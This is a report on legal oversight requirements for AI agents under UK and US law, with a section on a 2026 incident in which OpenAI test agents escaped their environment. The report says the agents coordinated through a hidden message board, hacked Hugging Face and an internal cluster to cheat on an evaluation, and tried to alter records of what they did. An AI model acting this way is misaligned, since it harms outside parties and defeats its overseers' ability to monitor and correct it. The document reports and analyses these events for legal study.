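# Binding oversight requirements for AI agents from regulators and state attorneys general

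## AI agents, oversight duties and what makes a rule binding

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning steps and acting through tools, accounts or other software. Businesses use agents to answer customers, pay refunds, file expense claims and write code, often with nobody watching each step. An oversight requirement is a duty to be able to watch, understand, stop, correct or account for what an agent does. Some of these duties are binding, meaning a breach itself carries a legal sanction, while others are only advice.

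Authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union are working out which duties apply to AI agents, mostly using laws that don't mention agents. In Britain, the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). According to the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), the financial regulator has no specific requirements for AI agents and holds firms to its existing rules. The law firm Benesch describes much the same approach among state attorneys general in the United States. Its *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026) lists consumer protection, civil rights and privacy statutes as their main tools against AI companies.

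### A shop's refund agent

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken. A chatbot can explain the returns policy and point to the right form. An agent can look up the order, check the delivery date against the policy, decide whether the customer qualifies, instruct the payment processor to return £40 and book a courier to collect the kettle. A chatbot that makes a mistake gives the customer a wrong answer, whereas an agent may wrongly pay out money or reject a valid claim, and may do so thousands of times before anybody notices.

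The DRCF similarly defines agents as systems that take in data, make decisions and carry out actions. An agent uses the information it finds in a loop of planning and acting, so the ability to search the web, which many assistants have, does not by itself make a system an agent. The definition is not limited to systems built on language models, so it can cover older rule-based software that a business may never have thought of as an agent.

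The DRCF gives the example of a large retailer's assistant that starts refunds and exchanges, among many other jobs. The assistant may place orders, apply discounts and issue vouchers within preset spending limits, and it passes other cases to staff. It also connects to payment firms, couriers and other agents that adjust prices. Several organisations are involved in such a system, including the developer, which builds the model or the agent, and the deployer, here the retailer, which uses it. When something goes wrong, each can blame the others, which the DRCF calls the "many hands problem". The retailer's dealings with its customers fall under consumer law, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) states in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for what an agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another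 company designed or supplied the agent.

How closely anyone needs to watch depends on how much the agent does alone. The DRCF uses a scale of five levels:

- A **tool** does only what a person asks in the moment, such as summarising a document. It could condense the kettle complaint for a clerk.
- An **assistant** plans a few steps, uses approved software and proposes the next move, but leaves the execution to a person. It would draft the refund and wait.
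- An **operator** handles a bounded job from start to finish once somebody has authorised it, copes with routine exceptions and reports back. The DRCF's example is an agent that submits an expense claim; a refund agent that pays claims under £50 by itself belongs here too.
- A **collaborator** starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, though a person still approves high-impact decisions. It might notice that one batch of kettles keeps failing and propose refunds for buyers who have not complained.
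- An **autonomous actor** makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help, perhaps under a budget limit and with a kill switch. It might run the shop's whole returns operation and rewrite the policy.

In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels and called the top two levels largely theoretical. Agents have improved quickly since, so that assessment may already be out of date. An agent's level also depends more on how it is deployed than on its model. For example, a shop that raises its automatic approval limit from zero to £50 turns an assistant into an operator without changing the software.

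### Five oversight duties

"Oversight" covers at least five jobs: keeping records, monitoring, allowing intervention, having a person review decisions, and reporting incidents. A law may impose only one of them. To see how they differ, suppose the shop extends its returns period from 30 days to 60 over Christmas, but the agent keeps refusing claims after day 30.

Reconstructing the error depends on record-keeping, usually an audit log, which is a time-stamped record of what an agent did, with what permission and on whose instruction. The DRCF suggests logging user interactions and reasoning steps, and tracing which agent performed which action. In the Christmas case, the log would also have to identify which version of the returns policy the agent applied, so that investigators could tell whether it had the old policy or misread the new one.

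Monitoring means looking at an agent's records or effects while the agent is in use. For refunds, the CMA wants someone with appropriate experience to review exchanges with customers regularly, and to check in particular that decisions reflect the right time limits and amounts. How much a firm should monitor is disputed. Industry respondents told the DRCF that following every step of a decision made by several agents is difficult in practice, and they favoured oversight of outputs and outcomes. That would probably catch the Christmas error, because refusals between day 31 and day 60 would jump. It would be much less likely to catch an agent sending a customer's details to the wrong company once, because no total would change.

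Intervention is the ability to pause, override, correct or shut down the agent. A business can do part of this in advance by capping the agent's spending and limiting the data it can reach. The rest depends on acting quickly once a fault appears, although correcting the agent does not help customers it has already refused. The CMA expects a business to act quickly on a fault, for example by changing prompts or workflows, and especially quickly where the agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers.

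In human review, a person with authority to change an agent's proposed or completed action examines that individual decision. According to the DRCF, UK data protection law requires human involvement where an agent processes personal information and its decisions could have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A refused £40 refund may well not have such effects; the DRCF's examples of decisions that could are offers of credit and loyalty discounts. The reviewer must be able to intervene meaningfully. The DRCF also warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who face too many approval requests begin to agree automatically.

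Incident reporting means telling an authority, or the people affected, that something has gone wrong. It is the hardest of the five duties to derive from general law, because a workable duty needs a definition of the incident, a deadline and a recipient. The CMA's March 2026 guidance, for example, calls for the shop to fix the refund agent quickly but does not call for it to notify the CMA.

### Instruments in order of force

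Any of these duties can appear in an act of parliament or in a letter requesting compliance. The table lists the instruments from strongest to weakest.

| Instrument | Who issues it | What follows a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | A legislature | The sanctions in the statute, such as fines, injunctions or compensation |
| Regulation | An agency or minister, using a power in a statute | Sanctions under the parent statute |
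| Court order | A judge | Contempt of court |
| Consent order or assurance | An authority and a firm, by agreement, sometimes with a court's approval | Civil penalties, contempt or a new suit, depending on its form |
| Supervisory expectation | A regulator that licenses or examines the firm | No sanction in itself; closer scrutiny, or action under an existing rule |
| Guidance | A regulator or attorney general | No sanction in itself; the underlying law still applies |
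| Letter | One or more authorities, to named firms | No sanction in itself; an investigation may follow |
| Voluntary pledge | The firm, alone or with others | No sanction in itself; a broken public promise may be deceptive |

Despite its name, an EU "regulation" such as the AI Act is legislation, so it belongs in the first row.

The ranking is based on the source of legal authority, not on the pressure a particular firm faces. Settlements are the clearest example of the difference. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a US federal agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. A firm facing FTC charges may sign a consent agreement without admitting liability (FTC, 2025). The FTC normally opens the agreement to 30 days of public comment before deciding whether to make the order final. Once the order is final, the firm is liable for a civil penalty, set by a federal court,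 for each violation.

Under the FTC Act itself, the FTC describes three main routes to civil penalties: breach of a final order, knowing breach of a trade regulation rule (a rule that defines specific unfair or deceptive practices), and knowing repetition of a practice that the FTC has already found unlawful in a litigated case against someone else. A first breach of the Act's general ban on unfair or deceptive practices is not one of these routes. So if a consent order requires a shop to log its agent's refusals and have a person check a sample each week, these ordinary good practices become duties, and the shop can face a civil penalty for each failure.

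In the lower half of the table, authorities often use firm language without creating any duty. Troutman Pepper Locke's *2025 State AG Year in Review*, another law firm's survey, records legal advisories on AI from California, Missouri, New Jersey and Oregon, and an August 2025 letter in which 44 attorneys general raised concerns with 13 technology companies about sexualised chatbot conversations with children. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies again, this time listing safeguards and warning that they could enforce existing state laws. The letter itself created no legal duty to follow the list, but it gave companies notice of what the attorneys general were looking for.

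### State attorneys general

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *What Attorneys General Do*, the officeholder serves as legal counsel to the state's agencies and legislature and also represents the public interest. Many attorneys general are elected, though the governor appoints New Jersey's, and the 2026 ballot included more than 30 attorney general races. Benesch argues that elections push them to act on AI before legal standards have settled. Benesch sells advice on this legal risk, but the incentive it describes does exist.

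State attorneys general get their powers over business mainly from consumer law. Every state and the District of Columbia has authorised its attorney general to enforce a statute against unfair or deceptive practices, according to the introduction to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, a law school text. The breadth of the statutes, the remedies and the procedure vary by state, but a case usually runs in roughly the following order.

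An attorney general's involvement often begins with complaints, in this case from customers of the shop who write that they cannot get their money back. Many offices offer mediation at this point, which generally depends on both sides cooperating voluntarily, according to NAAG's *Consumer Protection 101*. If the office receives several similar complaints, it may investigate instead.

The investigation is the first stage that brings real compulsion. Before filing any lawsuit, the office can issue a civil investigative demand, which is a compulsory request for documents or testimony. According to Open Casebook, most civil litigants lack this power. As an indication of its reach, the FTC can use the federal version to obtain existing documents, oral testimony, physical objects, and written reports or answers to questions. Written answers matter a good deal for agents because a shop that kept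 no log of refusals may still have to explain how the agent decided, who set its limits and who was checking. The recipient can petition the FTC to narrow or quash the demand. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court for an order, and the recipient faces penalties for contempt only if it defies that order.

Negotiation usually follows. The office may send a formal notice to stop the practice, or settle. NAAG distinguishes a settlement reached before any court complaint, which many states call an assurance, from a consent judgment, which resolves a complaint the attorney general has already filed. If talks fail, the attorney general sues. Possible remedies include injunctions, civil penalties, restitution for consumers, and suspension or loss of a licence. An oversight duty fits naturally in an injunction, since a court can order a firm to change how it runs an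 agent as well as to pay for what the agent did.

Attorneys general also act in groups. Benesch points out that a joint settlement can oblige a company to change its practices nationwide, even where the states' laws differ. For a shop that uses one AI agent to handle refunds across the country, such a settlement may amount to a national rule, even without national legislation.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

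The two basic tests come from federal law, and state versions vary. Under the FTC's test, a business's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer in that situation and is material, which roughly means that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. An AI refund agent that tells customers they have no right to return faulty goods would be a clear example. A shop that advertises human review of every refusal when no human reviews any might be another.

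To be unfair, a practice must injure consumers substantially, or be likely to, in a way they cannot reasonably avoid, and the injury must outweigh any benefits to consumers or competition. In the Christmas error, one lost £40 is small, but the total across thousands of customers may be substantial. Customers could hardly have avoided the loss, since the refusal came after they had paid. The shop would probably argue that the agent pays most valid claims faster than its staff did, but that speed did not depend on the wrong deadline, and fixing the deadline would have cost very little.

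Neither test requires intent or depends on whether a person or a machine dealt with the customer, so both apply readily to agents. Neither includes any of the five oversight duties, so a shop with no logs or reviewers does not breach either test on that ground alone. But poor oversight makes a breach more likely, lets it last longer and leaves the shop with little to offer in its defence. Benesch advises clients that evidence of how they tested and monitored a system can significantly affect the outcome.

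### When advice describes binding law

The DRCF says at the start of its paper that readers should not take it as an indication of any member's current or future policy. In the same paper, all four regulators agree that AI agents do not fall outside existing UK regimes. The paper creates no duties of its own, but a shop can still breach the data protection and consumer law it describes. The DRCF's later joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), also sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

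No authority can fine a shop merely for ignoring the CMA's advice to have an experienced person review its AI refund agent's conversations with customers. But if the agent denies customers the refunds that the Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives them for faulty goods, the shop is not complying with the Act, and breaches of consumer protection law can bring fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

An authority's description of the law can also go further than the law itself. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a company that deliberately steers its AI's outputs away from what consumers reasonably expect, even to comply with a state AI law, may be deceiving them. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a law firm's note, calls this a significant new theory. In the statement, the FTC also argues for pre-emption, the displacement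 of state law by federal law. The fact that the document is a policy statement does not by itself determine how much weight it deserves, because the FTC's accepted definition of deception also comes from a policy statement, while Congress wrote the unfairness test into the statute. A firm reading such a document has to check whether each passage rests on a statute and whether a court would read that statute the same way.

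## The 2026 escapes of test agents and the response of US authorities

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told the agents to do this and took days to notice. State attorneys general, the White House and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had all responded by the end of September. Only some of these responses can compel a company to act, and none is based on a law written for AI agents.

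### From May to August 2026

Hugging Face went public first, posting its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company said that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and it reported the matter to law enforcement. It did not know whose agents they were, and wrongly supposed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open model that never had any.

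On 19 July, three days after that post, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials inside the company's network. Staff connected the alert to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July. The company described an "unprecedented cyber incident", as quoted in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, traces the trouble back to May. During training in May and June, agents found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet, although OpenAI had not enabled either in many of the training environments. An internal team saw some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked one route and rebuilt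 the service, but the leaders handling the incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity evaluations, and by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

The intrusion into Hugging Face followed almost immediately. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that Hugging Face later counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. From 13 July the agents also moved further into OpenAI's internal network, where they gained full administrator access to a research cluster before staff began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July.

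The agents were, in effect, trying to cheat on a test that asked them to exploit flaws in software. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that were stuck looked for solutions on outside services. Many of them already had the answer they needed, but had concluded from the test's public documentation that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

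The published numbers of agents differ, partly because people use "agent" both for a model and for each running copy of it. The *Washington Examiner*'s account of Hugging Face's analysis mentions two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that OpenAI had not released. The *Examiner* headline *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* evidently counts copies. Outside researchers give a third figure, more than 1,200 agents, which covers collaboration that began as early as May.

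Other developers then disclosed escapes. The Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) states that Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their agents had entered the open web and carried out "dangerous and unlawful actions". The word "unlawful" comes from the attorneys general, not a court. Connecticut Daily Intel's *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) adds at least one Chinese laboratory to the list and describes an episode in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site. According to the attorneys general, OpenAI disclosed this episode only after news reports about it.

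### The intent problem in hacking law

Breaking into another company's computers is a crime in the United States, and the attorneys general pointed out that a human who did what these agents did would probably have committed one. It is much harder to say who the offender is when an agent does it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, discussed this problem at a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI" around the end of September. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that Ohm thinks agents' actions are not independent of their creators, but that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly suited to extending liability to what agents do.

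The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, currently requires that a person "intentionally access" a computer without authorisation, so a prosecutor must show that a person had that intention. In its recorded reasoning, one OpenAI agent called attacking Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized", then considered that it might still serve the goal. If a human hacker had written this, it would be close to a confession. But a model is not a person in law, and its reasoning is not the state of mind of anybody at OpenAI. The employees meant to run a test in a sealed environment. A company's intent normally comes from the people who act for it, so OpenAI does not obviously have the required intent either.

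A prosecutor might reply that OpenAI had fair warning, because one team had seen unauthorised internet access in late May and the company restarted its evaluations after the July outage. That seems to be good evidence of carelessness, and perhaps of recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a serious risk. But it is weak evidence that anyone intended to enter Hugging Face's computers, especially if the people who restarted the tests did not understand what the earlier team had seen. Hugging Face would have the same problem if it sued under the Act, since a civil claim also requires showing a violation.

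The gap arises when an agent goes beyond its instructions, which is also when oversight matters most. Someone who instructs an agent to break into a network has the necessary intent, and using software to do it is no defence. Consumer protection law does not have this gap, because neither the unfairness test nor the deception test requires intent. That is probably one reason why the authorities used it first.

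### A warning and a subpoena

The first state response came on 3 August, when fifteen Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told the company to keep every record of the incident, including any notes its agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping its controls (quoted in Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). They also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the hack until it could show it could run them responsibly.

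The request to keep records has more legal force than the demand to halt research. An attorney general cannot stop a company's research by letter, since that would take a court order. But a company that destroys evidence once it can see a lawsuit coming risks sanctions from the court that later hears the case. The request also addressed a practical risk that records would be lost. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board as a side effect of rebuilding its internal service in early July, and the *Examiner* reports that some of the models tried to delete or alter records of what they had done. A good deal survived, however, as OpenAI's August timeline quotes entries and reasoning from as far back as 12 May.

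Alabama, one of the fifteen, went further three weeks later. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents, data and information. OpenAI must answer the subpoena or contest it, whereas the August letter was a warning. The office is investigating whether OpenAI broke Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws.

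Proving that may be difficult. Consumer statutes concern dealings with consumers, and the model that drove the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so nobody in Alabama had bought it. The state's more promising route is probably to compare what OpenAI has told its customers about safety with its actual practice, and for that it needs the company's records. Iowa's office has since joined seven other states in a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in October over safety concerns about ChatGPT, which consumers do use, according to NewsRadio 1040 WHO's *Iowa, Seven Other States File Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

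### Twenty-six attorneys general write to Congress

On 23 September a second, larger group of attorneys general wrote to the four party leaders in Congress to ask for new legislation. The signatories represented 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. New York's Letitia James led the group, which was mostly Democratic. Oklahoma, whose attorney general is a Republican, was the only state to sign both this letter and the August one.

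The signatories asked Congress for a law that would provide:

- federal oversight of safety testing and standards, led by experts in model safety and using consistent benchmarks;
- government-led investigation of AI incidents, with public findings;
- safety infrastructure inside the companies, with experienced leaders who can make critical safety decisions free of pressure for profit;
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence;
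- safeguards against anticompetitive behaviour;
- no pre-emption of state AI laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules.

State attorneys general can issue subpoenas and sue, but they asked others to act, partly because of timing. Alabama issued its subpoena in late August, about six weeks after the attack and three months after the first signs of trouble inside OpenAI. An attorney general can establish afterwards what a company failed to watch, but general consumer law gives no standing power to inspect a test before it runs. Most of the items on the list are duties that apply in advance, and a company could breach them even if no consumer was injured and regardless of anyone's intent. One state also cannot easily set testing standards for the whole country, let alone negotiate with other governments.

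The attorneys general put more weight on incentives. They wrote that the laboratories might be able to prevent these harms on their own, but that "their incentives make it unlikely that they will act with sufficient speed". They blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching goals, for teaching agents to take reckless measures. They also accused OpenAI of initially playing down the incident as the work of a few agents pursuing a narrow testing goal. OpenAI's August account supports their criticism of the training, showing that risky shortcuts became more common, and were rewarded, during a training run that contributed to the model. But OpenAI also listed other causes, including impossible tasks and agents that adopted goals from one another.

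Some of the publicity around the letter overstates the case. The Oregon Department of Justice states in *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI "didn't monitor them or stop them", but OpenAI's monitoring eventually raised the alert, and the company then stopped the runs. According to the Connecticut newsletter, the letter itself makes the more defensible charge that OpenAI failed to monitor the agents adequately. Oregon's broader complaint that AI companies are "largely policing themselves" is harder to dispute on incident reporting. New York's law, which the letter cites, will require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but only from 1 January 2027.

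The demand about pre-emption protects the signatories' own powers, and *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) puts it on a separate line under the headline. Colorado, one of the signatories, has not always insisted on it. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, a separate letter about an AI moratorium, Colorado's attorney general accepted that federal law could appropriately displace state regulation if the federal framework was robust and state attorneys general could enforce it. By signing the September letter, Colorado supported a stricter position. Both positions demand state enforcement, which may be the point on which attorneys general would be least willing to compromise.

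As an instrument, the letter has no legal force at all. It imposes nothing on the companies and Congress may ignore it.

### The White House commitments

Six days later, on 29 September, President Trump and senior figures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes it as self-regulation.

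The companies agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The Straits Times' summary, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), also mentions protections against unintended access to systems, which is close to what went wrong in July. Trump said that about ten people would oversee the whole effort and that the accord was "morally binding". The text allows that the steps could become law "over time".

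The accord is "morally binding" but not legally binding, so no authority can penalise a company merely for breaking it. However, the companies made their promises in public, and Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce them. To meet the deception test, the FTC would have to show that a company's words or conduct were both misleading and material. The company could not defend itself simply by saying that the accord was voluntary, because it may not mislead customers about whether it is keeping a promise, even one it was free not to make.

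The strength of a deception case depends on what the company promised. Suppose a signatory tells business customers that an independent auditor has checked its agent controls, when the auditor is its own subsidiary. That would be a fairly ordinary deception case, because the statement is false, buyers can't discover this alone, and they have good reason to care. A case would be harder to make if an agent escaped from a company that had called its controls "robust" when they were decent but imperfect. "Robust" has no agreed meaning, and one escape would not prove that the claim was false when the company made it.

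A promise that a company later drops falls somewhere in between. If a signatory never forms its board committee, the FTC could argue that customers kept relying on the commitment. The company might reply that it meant to keep the promise when it signed, and that very few customers choose a chatbot because of the company's board committees. The FTC's presumption that express claims are material would help the agency, but the company's reply has some force if the promise appeared only in a document released by the president and never in the company's marketing. A company that repeats the commitments in its sales material therefore takes on more legal risk than one that only signs them.

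A successful first case would probably end in a consent order, not a civil penalty. That order could make a moral commitment legally binding, but only for the company under it. State attorneys general could try the same argument under their states' deception statutes, and they have less reason than a federal agency to protect an accord that the president sponsored.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

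On 30 September, the day after the ceremony, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating some of the same companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* describes an inquiry into the risks their technology may pose to consumers. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, also name METR, a more surprising subject because it evaluates the capabilities and risks of advanced AI models but does not build them or sell them to consumers.

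The scope of the FTC's investigation is less certain. Zweifel-Keegan relays reports that it covers safety controls for agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. He presents it as the FTC going after the companies behind the recent incidents, but Capelouto and Gold report that it began before OpenAI's model went rogue. CBS dates the opening to "this summer", which would fit June or early July. The Hugging Face attack therefore can't have prompted the investigation, though the FTC may well have widened it afterwards.

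The FTC may want METR's records, or it may be looking at METR's own conduct, for instance its relations with the companies whose models it tests. The agency can demand material from anyone who may hold relevant information, whether or not it suspects them of anything. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out a separate investigation of the models' behaviour in the July incident and published the findings on the same day as OpenAI's account. METR's conduct matters more because of the White House accord, which relies on independent outside auditors. Customers need an auditor to be independent if they are to trust its verdict, and an auditor's claim to be independent can be false.

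When the FTC confirmed the inquiry, Capelouto and Gold expected it to demand information from the companies in the following weeks. Those demands matter more for oversight than the announcement because they are compulsory, and neither of the other two national responses has compulsory powers behind it. The agency might ask OpenAI who approved restarting the evaluations in July and what that person knew about the events of May. Opening an investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law, and it creates no duty to monitor agents in future.

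### Ferguson on tools and the Rytr case

A few days earlier, at a Reuters event on 25 September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had said that this was not the time for new laws on agents and that authorities should first find out whether product liability and consumer protection law were enough. The 26 attorneys general had published the opposite recommendation the day before. Ferguson also warned against listening only to established companies about how they would like to be regulated.

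Ferguson objected to talking about agents as if they were people, because he thinks companies do this to avoid responsibility for results they caused. He said that if somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reaches a similar result by comparing an agent to an employee. The tool comparison is somewhat harsher on the company, because an employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who acted far outside the job, but a company cannot make that argument about a tool.

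His example fits the refund agent that wrongly rejects a claim, because the shop told the agent to decide claims. It fits the July incident less well, because OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face. The company describes the agents' conduct as actions "that no human directed". A closer comparison would be a machine that injures a passer-by after its owner has removed the guard, where the dispute would be about the owner's precautions.

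Such an argument can fit the unfairness test. The practice would be running capable hacking agents with reduced safeguards after an earlier warning. OpenAI could say that the tests had real benefits because it needs to know what its models can do before deciding how to protect the public from them. The FTC could answer that the tests would have been just as informative in a properly sealed environment. Substantial injury to consumers is harder to prove. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to limited internal data and advised its users to replace their access tokens, and OpenAI says that the incident did not affect its own customers' data. The FTC can also rely on likely injury, but it would need to show more than public alarm.

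Ferguson has insisted on this element himself. In 2024 the FTC reached a settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak. He argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid, and that penalising the developer of a general-purpose tool because other people could use it to deceive would stretch the agency's authority and discourage innovation. By the end of 2025 the FTC, now chaired by Ferguson, had vacated the order, concluding that the original action had not met the legal requirements and had placed an undue burden on AI innovation.

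The 2026 remarks differ in tone from the earlier position on Rytr, but the two are compatible. Rytr supplied a tool that customers might misuse, while OpenAI was running its own agents when they attacked somebody. On Ferguson's reasoning, responsibility lies with whoever uses the tool, which for agents will often be the deployer. In July OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so responsibility did not have to be divided between two parties.

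The question does arise for most commercial agents. If a shop buys a refund agent and sets it to reject valid claims, Ferguson's view suggests that the shop is responsible, and the developer can cite the Rytr dissent in its defence. If the agent rejects valid claims because of a fault the developer knowingly concealed, the developer has probably deceived the shop, and the dissent does not help it much. The withdrawn order also shows that duties based on a settlement can be fragile, since Rytr's obligations lasted only until the FTC's membership and priorities changed.

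### Audit trails as a "de facto federal standard"

Ferguson said at the Reuters event that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that this creates a "de facto federal standard", under which businesses will need unalterable logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits the company enforced. He thinks a business without such logs won't survive scrutiny under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices.

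This overstates the law. A conference remark carries even less legal weight than formal guidance, and Section 5 does not require companies to keep logs. The FTC would need to make a rule to impose that duty generally, or issue an order to impose it on a single company. The detailed specification is Zweifel-Keegan's, and he notes in the same passage that Ferguson rejects European-style prescriptive compliance. A company can also normally tell from a standard when it has done enough, but Ferguson did not specify how long to keep a log, how detailed it must be, or which agents need one.

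The weaker reading of "de facto", that companies will behave as if the duty existed, is more plausible. The head of the agency has told companies what kind of evidence he finds persuasive while the agency is investigating two of the largest AI developers. A business that receives a demand for information will be in a much better position if it can show which employee authorised a task and what the limits were, so lawyers will advise clients to keep such records. Insurers and large customers may also start asking for logs, and a company might then find it hard to operate without them, whatever the statute says.

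Good logs would not protect a company from liability, as the July incident illustrates. OpenAI had enough records to reconstruct the agents' messages and reasoning over more than two months, but people did not look at the right records in time, or did not pass on what they saw. Those records are now the best evidence of how long the problem went unrecognised, so a company that keeps detailed logs and never reads them may make the case against itself easier to prove.

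The remark could still lead to a legal duty if the FTC's investigation ends in a consent order that requires a company to keep such logs. Other companies would probably copy the terms.

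## New York's and California's laws on frontier AI developers

New York and California have passed laws covering companies that train the most powerful AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws regulate models rather than agents as such, but they cover some cases in which a model escapes its developer's control or deceives its developer. OpenAI's agents behaved in a very similar way in the summer of 2026, but California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report.

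### Companies and models covered

New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, and the two now share most of their definitions. Both the amended text from the New York State Senate and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California act, define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model, using or intending to use that much computing power. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

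New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, while California's has no express geographical limit, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster. New York also exempts academic research at its universities.

### Safety frameworks

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capabilities that would trigger extra precautions, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the response to incidents. The most relevant topic for agents is the use of models inside the company. The developer must explain how it manages the resulting risks, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". This requirement could cover a research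 agent that evades its monitor, even if no customer ever uses that agent.

Both laws let a developer choose its own safety thresholds and precautions, with no minimum standard, but the developer can face a penalty for failing to follow them. This gives a developer's framework more legal force than the White House accord of September 2026, under which an authority would have to prove that a broken promise misled somebody. If a developer promises in its framework that staff will review every alert about an internal agent within a day, and the alerts sit unread for two weeks, the attorney general could sue over the broken commitment alone.

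Developers have a reason to promise little in their frameworks, which is an obvious weakness of both laws. A commitment to "appropriate monitoring", for example, would be very hard to enforce. New York's wording is slightly stricter, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A developer may also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

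Both laws require a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments, and of any outside evaluators' involvement, before releasing a new frontier model. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California it can set another reasonable schedule by giving written notice, but in New York the regulator has to agree to the change. Both laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

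### Reports, penalties and lawsuits

The two laws differ most in their deadlines and enforcement.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it did |
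| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for these penalties | The attorney general only | The attorney general; the act creates no private right to sue |
| Registration | None | Large developers must file a disclosure statement or face a penalty of $1,000 a day |

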